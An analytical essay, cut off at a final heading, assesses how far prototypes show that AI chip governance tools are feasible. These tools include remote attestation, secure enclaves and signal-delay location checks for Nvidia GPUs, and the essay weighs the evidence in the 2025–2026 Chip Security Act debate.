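# What prototypes show about whether AI governance mechanisms are feasible

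## Prototypes, readiness claims and remote attestation

Technical mechanisms for AI governance are hardware and software tools that let one party check facts about another party's AI systems without relying on its word. Proposed uses include confirming that an exported chip is still in the country named on its licence, testing a company's model without seeing the model's internals, and confirming that a developer trained a model in the way it reported. A government might use such checks to enforce export controls, and rival states might use them to monitor an agreement. Most of these tools are new, and for several the main evidence of feasibility is a prototype.

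The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's web page *The Chip Security Act* supports a US bill of the same name against the smuggling of advanced AI chips. It answers the objection that the technology is not feasible partly by saying, "Working prototypes already exist on Nvidia H100 chips." The H100 is a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia sells for AI data centres, and the prototype estimates its location from the travel time of signals between the chip and servers at known places. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite its absence as a reason for doubt.

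The complaint is fair as far as it goes, since nobody can have fleet-wide results for a system that no fleet runs. But it leaves open how much the prototype shows, and one way to find out is to hold it against the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that exported chips carry a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether anyone has diverted them, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Signal timing meets that standard if, on the day the bill becomes law, it can reliably reveal diversion for the whole range of chips that the bill covers, when some of their holders are smugglers. The prototype ran on an H100, and a small team built it in a few weeks, as the Foundation for American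 Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) relates. That is good evidence that the approach is possible and cheap to try. It is not much evidence about the rest. (The bill itself does not depend on signal timing, because it accepts other mechanisms too, on-site audits among them.)

### What a prototype can show

Writers on this subject use the terms for stages of development loosely. Here, a proof of concept is a working version that shows something is possible at all, usually small and run by its makers. A pilot is a limited trial among the organisations that would use a system, with real or stand-in assets. A product is something a vendor supplies and supports for customers who choose it. Deployment means routine use across all the devices or users that a rule covers.

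*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), for instance, describes its test of a Google model on private test questions as a "pilot" in the abstract and as a "live deployment" later. By the definitions here it was a pilot, because the organisations that would use the system took part, with a real model and real questions, but nobody was yet using it routinely.

According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location software and planned to offer it as an option that customers could install. Operators who install such software learn roughly where their chips are, but a smuggler will not install it. So even a finished product with satisfied customers can be far from the kind of deployment that a rule against smuggling needs.

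"It works" can therefore mean at least four things, of roughly rising strength:

- It works once. One successful run is enough, provided that the makers describe it well enough for others to repeat.
- It works when everyone cooperates. This takes a record of many runs at different sites, on different networks and hardware versions, with error rates: how often the system flags an honest user, and how often it misses a real fault.
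- It works across a fleet. A fleet contains old firmware, machines under repair, resold chips and data centres with no outside connection. Small error rates also turn into large numbers. If a check wrongly flags one chip in a thousand, a single round of checks on a million chips yields a thousand false alarms, and somebody has to look into each of them. Evidence for this claim comes from running the system at or near full scale.
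- It works against an adversary, meaning a party that gains from a false result and works to produce one. Here the evidence has to come from skilled people who try to defeat the system with the time, money and physical access that a real cheat would have.

Claims that a system is secure and that it can be deployed at scale need separate evidence. A system can run on millions of devices for years only because nobody has had a reason to attack it, and one that survives a determined attack in a laboratory may still be unworkable in ten thousand data centres.

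Some disputes about feasibility come from confusing these claims. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, it is evidence that the tracking can be built, but not that it has been tested.

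Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more careful about the distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but concluded that until research makes substantial progress, cheats could probably get round checks built into chips or attached to them. Their list of remaining work has separate entries for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which people test a system by trying to defeat it.

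### How remote attestation works

Many of the proposed mechanisms use remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement of its identity and software and someone elsewhere checks it. The party whose compliance is in question is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. A location check needs attestation so that the verifier knows a genuine AI chip answered the signal, not an ordinary computer standing in for it. A confidential test of a model needs it so that the outside tester knows what software will handle the test questions.

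The general scheme applies to any device. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe it in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Nvidia's version on the H100 is much less well documented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting exchanges between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents and papers.

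Remote attestation relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Attestation on an H100 works roughly as follows.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key, unique to each chip, into fuses on the silicon. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it.
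2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the chip, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. A chain of further certificates connects it to a root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself and which the verifier must already trust.
3. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one, that is, takes its hash, before handing over control. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader must have no way to alter the record about itself.
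4. The GPU combines its built-in secret with the measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair. The private half is the attestation key, with which the chip signs its reports. The original key signs a certificate for the new one, so the chain of trust continues.
5. The verifier sends a challenge that contains a nonce, a fresh random number. Without it, the prover could record a good reply and send it again later.
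6. The chip replies with a signed report that includes the nonce and the measurements. On the H100 the report holds 64 measurement records, plus information that identifies the firmware and driver versions.
7. The verifier checks the reply. It starts from its own copy of the root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one, works through the chain, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It checks the signature and the nonce. Then it fetches the values that approved firmware and drivers should produce, from another Nvidia service, and compares them with the report. One mismatch is enough for failure.

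A reply that passes all of these checks shows only that someone with a key that Nvidia vouches for signed this list of hashes after the verifier produced its nonce. To conclude that a genuine H100 started up with the approved software, the verifier must also assume that the key has never left the chip and that the lowest layer, which has nothing beneath it to measure it, works as the maker says. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust, and the verifier mostly takes the maker's word that it works.

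Even if both premises hold, the attestation report leaves much unknown, including the chip's location. The same chip with the same firmware gives an equally valid reply in Texas and in Shenzhen, so a location check needs a separate measurement.

The reply also does not show who holds the chip. The certificate identifies an individual device, so a verifier with good sales records could tell which chip answered, but not who has it now. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related problem in office networks. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, but a manufacturer's endorsement covers every laptop it makes and so does not show which ones belong to the company. They add that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises and distrust the same devices when someone else holds them. In AI governance, the prover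 usually owns the chip and keeps it on its own premises, where it could attempt such attacks.

The hashes also describe the software only as it was at start-up, which may be long before the chip signed the report, and the machine's state can change a moment after the signature. For example, Trask and colleagues note that if the approved software includes a remote login service, an administrator can log in and change the code once the outsider has accepted the hash. They also point out that a hash identifies a program without describing it. Unless outsiders can rebuild the program from source code and get an identical file, they learn only that the machine runs some fixed software, not which software it is.

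Attestation also covers only chips that respond to requests for it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared data centres as different problems, and even a perfect attestation system would leave most of the search still to do.

### Secure enclaves and whom the user must trust

Some of these gaps narrow if the machine also shuts out its own operator. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the operator is not meant to read or alter. Confidential computing is the commercial name for running workloads inside one. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the operating system's kernel cannot access an enclave's memory, debugging tools that could watch or change a running program do not work inside it, and the enclave can produce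 a signed attestation of the code it runs. The usual threat model assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the machine.

Enclaves were first built into ordinary processors (CPUs), and Intel and AMD both offer them. These were of limited use for AI, which runs mostly on GPUs. In 2023, Nvidia extended the technology to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper as the first GPU family to support it. Users do not have to rewrite their applications to use it.

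The H100 needs a CPU enclave to do this, and the two exchange data over a connection that the design treats as untrusted. A program in the CPU enclave encrypts the data and puts it in shared, unprotected memory. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has tampered with it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU sends results back the same way.

Large AI systems run on many chips at once, and the H100's protection is weaker in that setting. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the fast direct link between GPUs, so secure traffic between several H100s has to go through the host machine. Gu and colleagues had a machine with eight H100s but tested only one, because confidential computing on that machine did not support more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes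 a system using Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, that encrypts traffic between GPUs. A remote party checks a report from the system's CPU together with one from the GPU.

The user must still trust several parties. According to Trask and colleagues, breaking the guarantees would require the cloud provider and the hardware maker to collude, so the central assumption is that they will not. An H100 system involves two hardware makers, Nvidia for the GPU and either Intel or AMD for the CPU, and a break in the CPU enclave also undermines the GPU's protection. Both makers must keep their certification keys safe. The user also relies on Nvidia's online services for the list of revoked certificates and for the expected measurements.

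Outsiders can inspect little of this because much of the H100's security firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues tested the chip from outside by reading about four million addresses in its control registers, as a hostile host machine might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned data. Nvidia does not document what most registers do, so the researchers could not say whether the exposed ones matter.

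Descriptions of enclaves differ most on how well they resist physical attack. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access". Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, is more limited. It covers an attacker who taps the connection between CPU and GPU, rewrites firmware or removes the GPU from the machine. It excludes one who opens the chip's package to probe the inside, on the grounds that this is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, likewise aims only to make an attack by the machine's owner not worth the trouble.

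Whether an attack is worth the trouble depends on what the owner stands to gain. A cloud company that spied on its customers would risk its whole business. But a smuggler, or a state that wants its chips to report falsely, has the hardware to itself for years and can accept ruining some of it. The attacker also gains more than one chip's data, because anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign false reports on any computer, even one without an enclave.

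## Locating AI chips by signal delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways to make the separate measurement that a location check needs. GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. A machine's internet address is also unreliable, because the owner can send traffic through a proxy in another country. Brass and Aarne choose signal delay. No message travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip shows that it is nearby.

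### The protocol and its arithmetic

Brass and Aarne leave most of the cryptography unspecified. A later design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on their paper and specifies more of the cryptography. Together, the two describe a check that works roughly as follows.

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and records the time.
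2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange themselves, so the CPU beside the GPU passes the messages on. The CPU must have no way to copy the key or sign anything itself.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Nobody can sign a nonce before seeing it, so the chip's holder cannot send the answer early.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest round trip, since congestion only makes trips longer.
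5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result gives a circle on the map with the landmark at its centre, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

The radius of each circle comes from a short formula:

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time, p is the time the chip takes to sign, and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 ms and the signing time is negligible, the signal takes 5 ms each way. The chip is then at most 1,000 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, and at most 1,500 km away whatever it travelled through.

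A verifier should subtract from the round-trip time only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If it subtracts 4 ms for a step that a cheat has cut to 1 ms, the circle's radius comes out 300 km too small at fibre speed. Subtracting nothing is safe, but then every millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius.

### When the circle is small enough

To enforce export controls, a regulator only needs to know that a chip is outside restricted countries, not exactly where it is. One circle of possible locations is enough to show this if it includes no restricted territory.

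Brass and Aarne illustrate this with a landmark in Osaka and public figures for ping times between data centres. In their example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 ms one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and, they conclude, makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes Japan and most of China. This delay can't confirm that the chip is in Japan, but it doesn't show that the chip is in China either, so investigators would have to follow up.

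The method separates the two cases, but only by a small margin. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so the circle's radius is more than twice the true distance, and the nearest corner of China is just outside the circle. The calculation also assumes fibre speed. A radio or laser link could come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, and at that speed a signal travels about 1,400 km in 4.665 ms, far enough to reach Shanghai. To guard against such links, a verifier would have to fail the honest chip in Tokyo. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that assuming the vacuum speed might fail honest chips in more than half of cases.

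A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem there, so precision depends largely on how many landmarks someone pays for and where they are. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out that a chip is in Qingdao only if the chip's reply arrives within 6 ms. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 ms. But IAPS expected a few landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because restricted countries are far away.

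The paper estimated that the system would need several dozen landmarks in total at most, and would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is still small next to a large chip maker's profits, and I do not expect cost to decide whether the method is feasible.

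### Accuracy on real networks

The circles are wider than they would be if signals travelled in straight lines, because internet traffic follows cables and commercial agreements. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, against a direct distance of about 7,500 km. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in that time, farther than the distance between any two points on Earth, so the measurement rules out no location. Repeating the measurement removes the effect of temporary congestion but not of a permanent detour.

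*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field study, on ordinary computers, of a system that lets members of a blockchain network prove their locations to one another. The system calculates an uncertainty for each machine, which is the farthest it could be from the place it claims. With 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was under 100 km for about 45% of honest machines and under 1,000 km for about 95%. For the remaining 5% or so, it was at least 1,000 km, roughly the distance from Osaka to the nearest part of China.

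*Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2018) describes a different test, meant for web users who may lie about where they are. Three trusted servers form a triangle around the place that the user claims. They send timestamps to one another through the user's browser and use them to calculate the delay between the user and each server. If a point lies inside a triangle, the three smaller triangles that connect it to the corners have the same total area as the large one, and if it lies outside, their total area is greater. The servers calculate these areas using delays as the lengths of the sides, and accept the claim if the total area of the small triangles is no more than that of the large one plus a tolerance. This avoids converting delays into kilometres, which is the main source of error in other methods.

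Abdou and van Oorschot report a trial on 80 North American computers in the PlanetLab research network. For each of 34 triangles, three computers acted as the servers and the other 77 as users. The triangles ranged in area from that of a circle with a 100 km radius to that of a circle with a 400 km radius. With 600 rounds of measurement per user, the test wrongly accepted 1.0% and wrongly rejected 2.0%, excluding users just inside an edge. These rates roughly doubled with only ten rounds.

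These results are good, but the users in the trial followed the protocol, so the error rates reflect network conditions and don't measure how often cheating would succeed. The rates may also mean something different for AI chips, because thousands of chips can share one data centre and one network connection. A single bad route would probably cause all of them to be flagged every time.

Location estimates may also be less accurate where chips are smuggled. The design note cites work that reached a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, but Europe and North America have dense networks, while Transformer describes smuggling routes through Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia. The design note says that accuracy in the permitted countries still "requires empirical validation". For sites near a restricted border, it suggests either more landmarks or satellite positioning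 with authenticated signals. The satellite option would require the owner to install an antenna.

### What a cheat can and cannot do

A chip's holder can always slow the reply, for example by holding messages back or sending them by a longer route. This enlarges the circle of possible locations and makes the chip look farther away. Sheng and colleagues point out that the holder cannot make an honest landmark measure too short a time, because the reply cannot leave before the challenge arrives. Delay therefore does not help someone who has to prove that a chip is close to a landmark. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that a very wide range of possible locations could itself alert a regulator.

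The argument holds only if the verifier treats a slow reply as a failure. Some geolocation methods instead compute the most likely position from all the delays, and a cheat can shift that position by slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 attack of this kind that moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Abdou and van Oorschot write that a cheat who can also shorten the measured delays can fake a chosen location to within a few tens of kilometres.

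Proxies are less of a problem for locating chips than for locating web users. A chip signs the nonce with its own key, so a proxy in the claimed country that lacks the key must forward the nonce to the chip and wait for the signature, which adds to the measured time. Browsers have no such key, so Abdou and van Oorschot proposed sending small puzzles with the timestamps to make a proxy serving many cheating users fall behind.

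A path that is faster than the verifier assumed is more dangerous. Brass and Aarne worry about dark fibre, spare cable that a customer can lease for private traffic. Light in dark fibre still covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so a circle calculated from that speed will still contain the chip. But many systems draw smaller circles, based on how far signals usually travel in a given time on the public internet. The ping between Tokyo and Osaka, for instance, works out at about 86 km per millisecond. If a verifier used that rate and a smuggler had a direct private line from Shanghai to Osaka, about 1,360 km, the signal would take 6.8 ms, and the verifier would place the chip within about 590 km of Osaka and clear it.

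The smaller circles involve a trade-off, because they also make the system accurate enough to be useful. The design note recommends this kind of calibration, using a curve that about 95% of past measurements fall below, and argues that using dark fibre takes significant resources and risks detection. Brass and Aarne think a determined adversary would have little trouble leasing some. They estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Transformer cites a finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, and the rent would be little obstacle to a business of that size.

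An adversary could also take over a landmark and report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues guard against this by discarding the most restrictive results, up to the share of landmarks they assume to be dishonest. Their analysis also assumes that the dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. But a government would more likely seize the landmarks within its reach, which may be the ones that matter for locating chips near its border.

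If someone copies a chip's attestation key, any computer in Kuala Lumpur could use it to answer on time for a chip in Shenzhen, which would defeat the check. Tee and Happel therefore propose, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identifying chips by their physical irregularities.

Finally, a chip can respond only when it is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method reveals little while chips are being shipped or warehoused. According to Transformer, that is typically when smuggling happens. Diversion would be detected later, if the chip failed to report from its approved site. But a smuggled chip whose new owner blocks the landmarks looks the same as one that is in storage, broken, or in a data centre with no outside connection. The method can find such chips only if somebody keeps a register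 of where each chip should be and follows up when one stops responding.

### The H100 demonstration

Supporters of the Chip Security Act cite the prototype on Nvidia's H100, but very little about it is public. Transformer's account is among the fullest, and it says only that the demonstration succeeded on H100s and used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary" and successful, but cite no write-up of it. There seems to be no public technical report that gives the builders' names, the number of chips, the locations of the chips and landmarks, the signing time, or the error in the results. There is also no public sign that anyone tried to cheat.

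The demonstration still showed that an H100 can give a signed answer within a timed exchange over the internet. Computers have timed each other this way for decades, but Nvidia did not design its attestation for timing, and slow or irregular signing could have obscured the signal delay. The use of Google's servers also suggests that landmarks need no special equipment, although the design note warns that data centres on private backbone networks can add delays of their own.

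However, people outside the project cannot tell whether the prototype would have distinguished Tokyo from Shanghai because they don't have the timings, and they cannot repeat the test without a description of it.

Evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from other work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). At the speed of signals in fibre, this requires a reply within 0.8 ms. That limit includes the time taken to sign the reply, unless the verifier can safely subtract it. The landmark would have to be in or near the chip's metropolitan area.

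*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) shows that such figures are possible in a well-covered region. The researchers rented several Nvidia GPUs and used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices, to time the connections to the machines that held them. For a B200, a Blackwell chip, 168 devices placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named. The nearest device measured a delay of 0.79 ms, which means the machine was within 79 km of it. The researchers had excluded one other device because its reading was physically impossible for its registered location, which suggests that the locations of the measurement devices need checking too.

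Results were worse when fewer landmarks were nearby. For an older V100 chip, the estimate was within 270 km of the stated site. In another test with 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the method could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik.

Alpay and Alpay checked each result against 11 false locations, and with the large network they rejected all 11 for both chips. But the false locations were only points on a map, and no host tried to disguise where it was. The devices also timed the host computer's replies through an open network port, and the GPU signed nothing during the exchange. So the study has the measurements that the H100 demonstration lacks, but not the signed reply from the chip, and no public test combines the two.

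### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has privately demonstrated location software that uses the GPU's confidential computing features and measures the delay in communication with Nvidia's own servers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software's accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services and that Nvidia expected to offer it on Blackwell chips first. Judging by the field studies, that could mean errors of anywhere from tens of kilometres to more than a thousand.

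The feature was to be part of a larger product for companies that run many GPUs. Nvidia announced an optional service that monitors power use, configuration and errors. Part of the software is open source, so customers can see what it sends. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia had said the service contains no hardware tracking technology, kill switch or backdoor and cannot change how a GPU behaves. TechSpot described a dashboard that shows the physical location of the GPUs. This does not establish that the dashboard uses signal delay, since an operator can enter the address of each site.

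Nvidia has since released the service as Fleet Intelligence, which is free for its Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia lists the main functions as inventory, health reports and attestation. It is unclear whether the release includes location by signal delay. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described that technology as in development.

According to Nvidia's installation notes, the released attestation feature works only on Blackwell and later chips, while the rest of the service also supports Hopper chips. Owners of H100s, which are Hopper chips, can therefore monitor them with Fleet Intelligence but cannot use it to get the signed proof of identity that a location check needs.

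## How the location prototype was used in the Chip Security Act debate

Installing Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia released it. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips exported from the United States, and supporters have used the H100 prototype to argue that this is realistic. How much the prototype has to show depends on the bill's requirements, which lawmakers have changed considerably since introducing it.

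### What the bill requires

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Republican Bill Huizenga as lead sponsor, Foster as co-lead, and Republican Tom Cotton as sponsor of the Senate companion.

The original text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that exported chips carry mechanisms "that implement location verification", using techniques that were feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. Commerce would also study further mechanisms. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, extended the deadline to one year but kept the location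 verification requirement.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is even looser. Rehman, who has no legal training but quotes the text at length, compares its deadlines with the original ones and assumes industry pressure explains the difference.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
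| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Study of further mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may", within two years of the study |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

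The change in the second row matters most for the prototype. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site now count as a mechanism, and Commerce decides which mechanism to require, so it could carry out the law even if signal timing failed completely. The prototype is now mainly evidence about which mechanism Commerce should choose. The words "to the maximum extent practicable" also lower the standard, since they probably let Commerce accept a method with known gaps if nothing better is available.

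Under the March text of the Chip Security Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, must be notified whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a milder duty, perhaps from an earlier version, in which companies notify the authorities only if they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The difference matters a lot for signal timing, because the circle of possible locations for a chip that has not been diverted may include part of China. That result is not evidence of diversion, but it still fails to confirm that the chip is where it should be.

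### From committee to the defence bill

Supporters tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the Senate version in mid-November.

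Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the three bills had needed only Scott's approval, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. Besides the Chip Security Act, the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

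Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang conceded smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang had earlier said there was "no evidence" of diversion. On 5 December, when the Chip Security Act was not yet law, McGuire (2026) judged in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress was likely to pass the three measures by the end of the year.

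### The argument for readiness

The Action Fund's other page on the bill, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, has a section headed "Location Verification Is Proven Technology". It states that signal timing "can be deployed at scale" and that working prototypes on Nvidia chips "confirm feasibility". A Heritage Foundation commentary also cites the H100 demonstration. The American Security Fund and GeoComply instead base their arguments on commercial geolocation that already works. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a business interest in the outcome.

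Spelled out, the argument from the prototype to a mandate needs something like these premises:

1. An AI chip can return a signed reply that a distant server can time. The H100 prototype supports this directly.
2. The timing is precise enough to separate permitted places from restricted ones wherever buyers install chips. The prototype adds almost nothing here, because its builders published no measurements. The field studies on other computers give mixed support.
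3. Chip makers can add the method to every covered chip through a software update. The prototype makes this plausible for the H100, and the Action Fund adds that AI chips already support attestation and already report their temperature and power use. The bill covers other models and other makers too.
4. The system runs across a whole fleet with few false alarms. A small demonstration cannot show this.
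5. Smugglers cannot cheaply defeat it. Nobody is known to have tried to cheat the prototype.
6. Somebody investigates when a check fails. This depends on staff and budgets.

The prototype therefore supports the first premise and gives some support to the third. Advocates also cite Nvidia, which has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Action Fund takes the company at its word. This is good evidence, because Nvidia knows its own chips best and had reasons not to concede the point. But it supports the same premises as the prototype, since Nvidia could be confident that it can write the software without knowing how often the software would flag an honest customer in Jakarta.

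The evidence from commercial geolocation, by contrast, comes from large systems that people actually try to cheat, but the setting is different. A gambling site can refuse bets from anyone who fails its location check, so its users have a reason to keep the check working. A smuggled chip would keep computing after a failed check, as the Action Fund itself stresses when it answers the charge that the bill creates a kill switch.

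The Action Fund also calls signal timing "secure and widely deployed", which is hard to reconcile with its complaint that opponents are demanding a deployment that they are also blocking. It is presumably referring to related methods, such as those that websites use.

Better evidence about fleets has since come from Nvidia. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses signal delay and other server data to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. This supports the fourth premise far better than an H100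 test by a small team, although the number of GPUs covered does not show how often the assessments are wrong. It also suggests that the prototype matters less to the debate than it did in 2025.

### The case against a mandate

According to the Action Fund, technology and semiconductor trade associations argued in a letter that the technology was untested and needed years of further review. They also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no outside connection, so no outside server could time their chips' responses.

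The objection about air-gapped sites is correct for signal timing, but it does not count against the bill, which accepts audits instead. "Untested" was also a fair description of the public evidence, at least on accuracy and resistance to cheating. The Semiconductor Industry Association's further claim that tracking was potentially infeasible is harder to defend, since its member Nvidia has conceded that the software can be built.

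Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its position is more consistent than its critics allow, because a company can believe it could build a location check and still object to a law that forces foreign customers to run one. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warned that tracking requirements could make US chip companies less competitive, and the Software & Information Industry Association raised similar concerns. A foreign bank or ministry that buys thousands of GPUs may not want them to send reports to an American company under an American law, whatever the reports contain, and it may eventually have other suppliers.

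Critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The Action Fund responds that signal timing needs no new hardware, cannot reveal what a chip is computing, and would leave companies in charge of the data. The bill states that it does not require kill switches or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area).

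These differences make the comparison a poor one technically, but they may not reassure a wary customer. Much of the H100's security firmware is closed, so a buyer cannot fully check what it does. Newsroom America reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, operators would need licences for advanced GPUs, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Anyone who suspects that location checks are a first step towards remote control could cite this plan as evidence.

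Nvidia itself now imposes tracking on some of its foreign customers, which weakens the claim that customers would not accept it. Nvidia did so under heavy political pressure, however, so this does not prove that tracking loses no sales. Customers may also prefer a location check to the alternatives, such as a refused export licence. The Action Fund argues that without verification, the US government must either restrict exports broadly or tolerate smuggling. McGuire writes that on 16 November the administration introduced a rule requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

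### Whether more study is a fair demand

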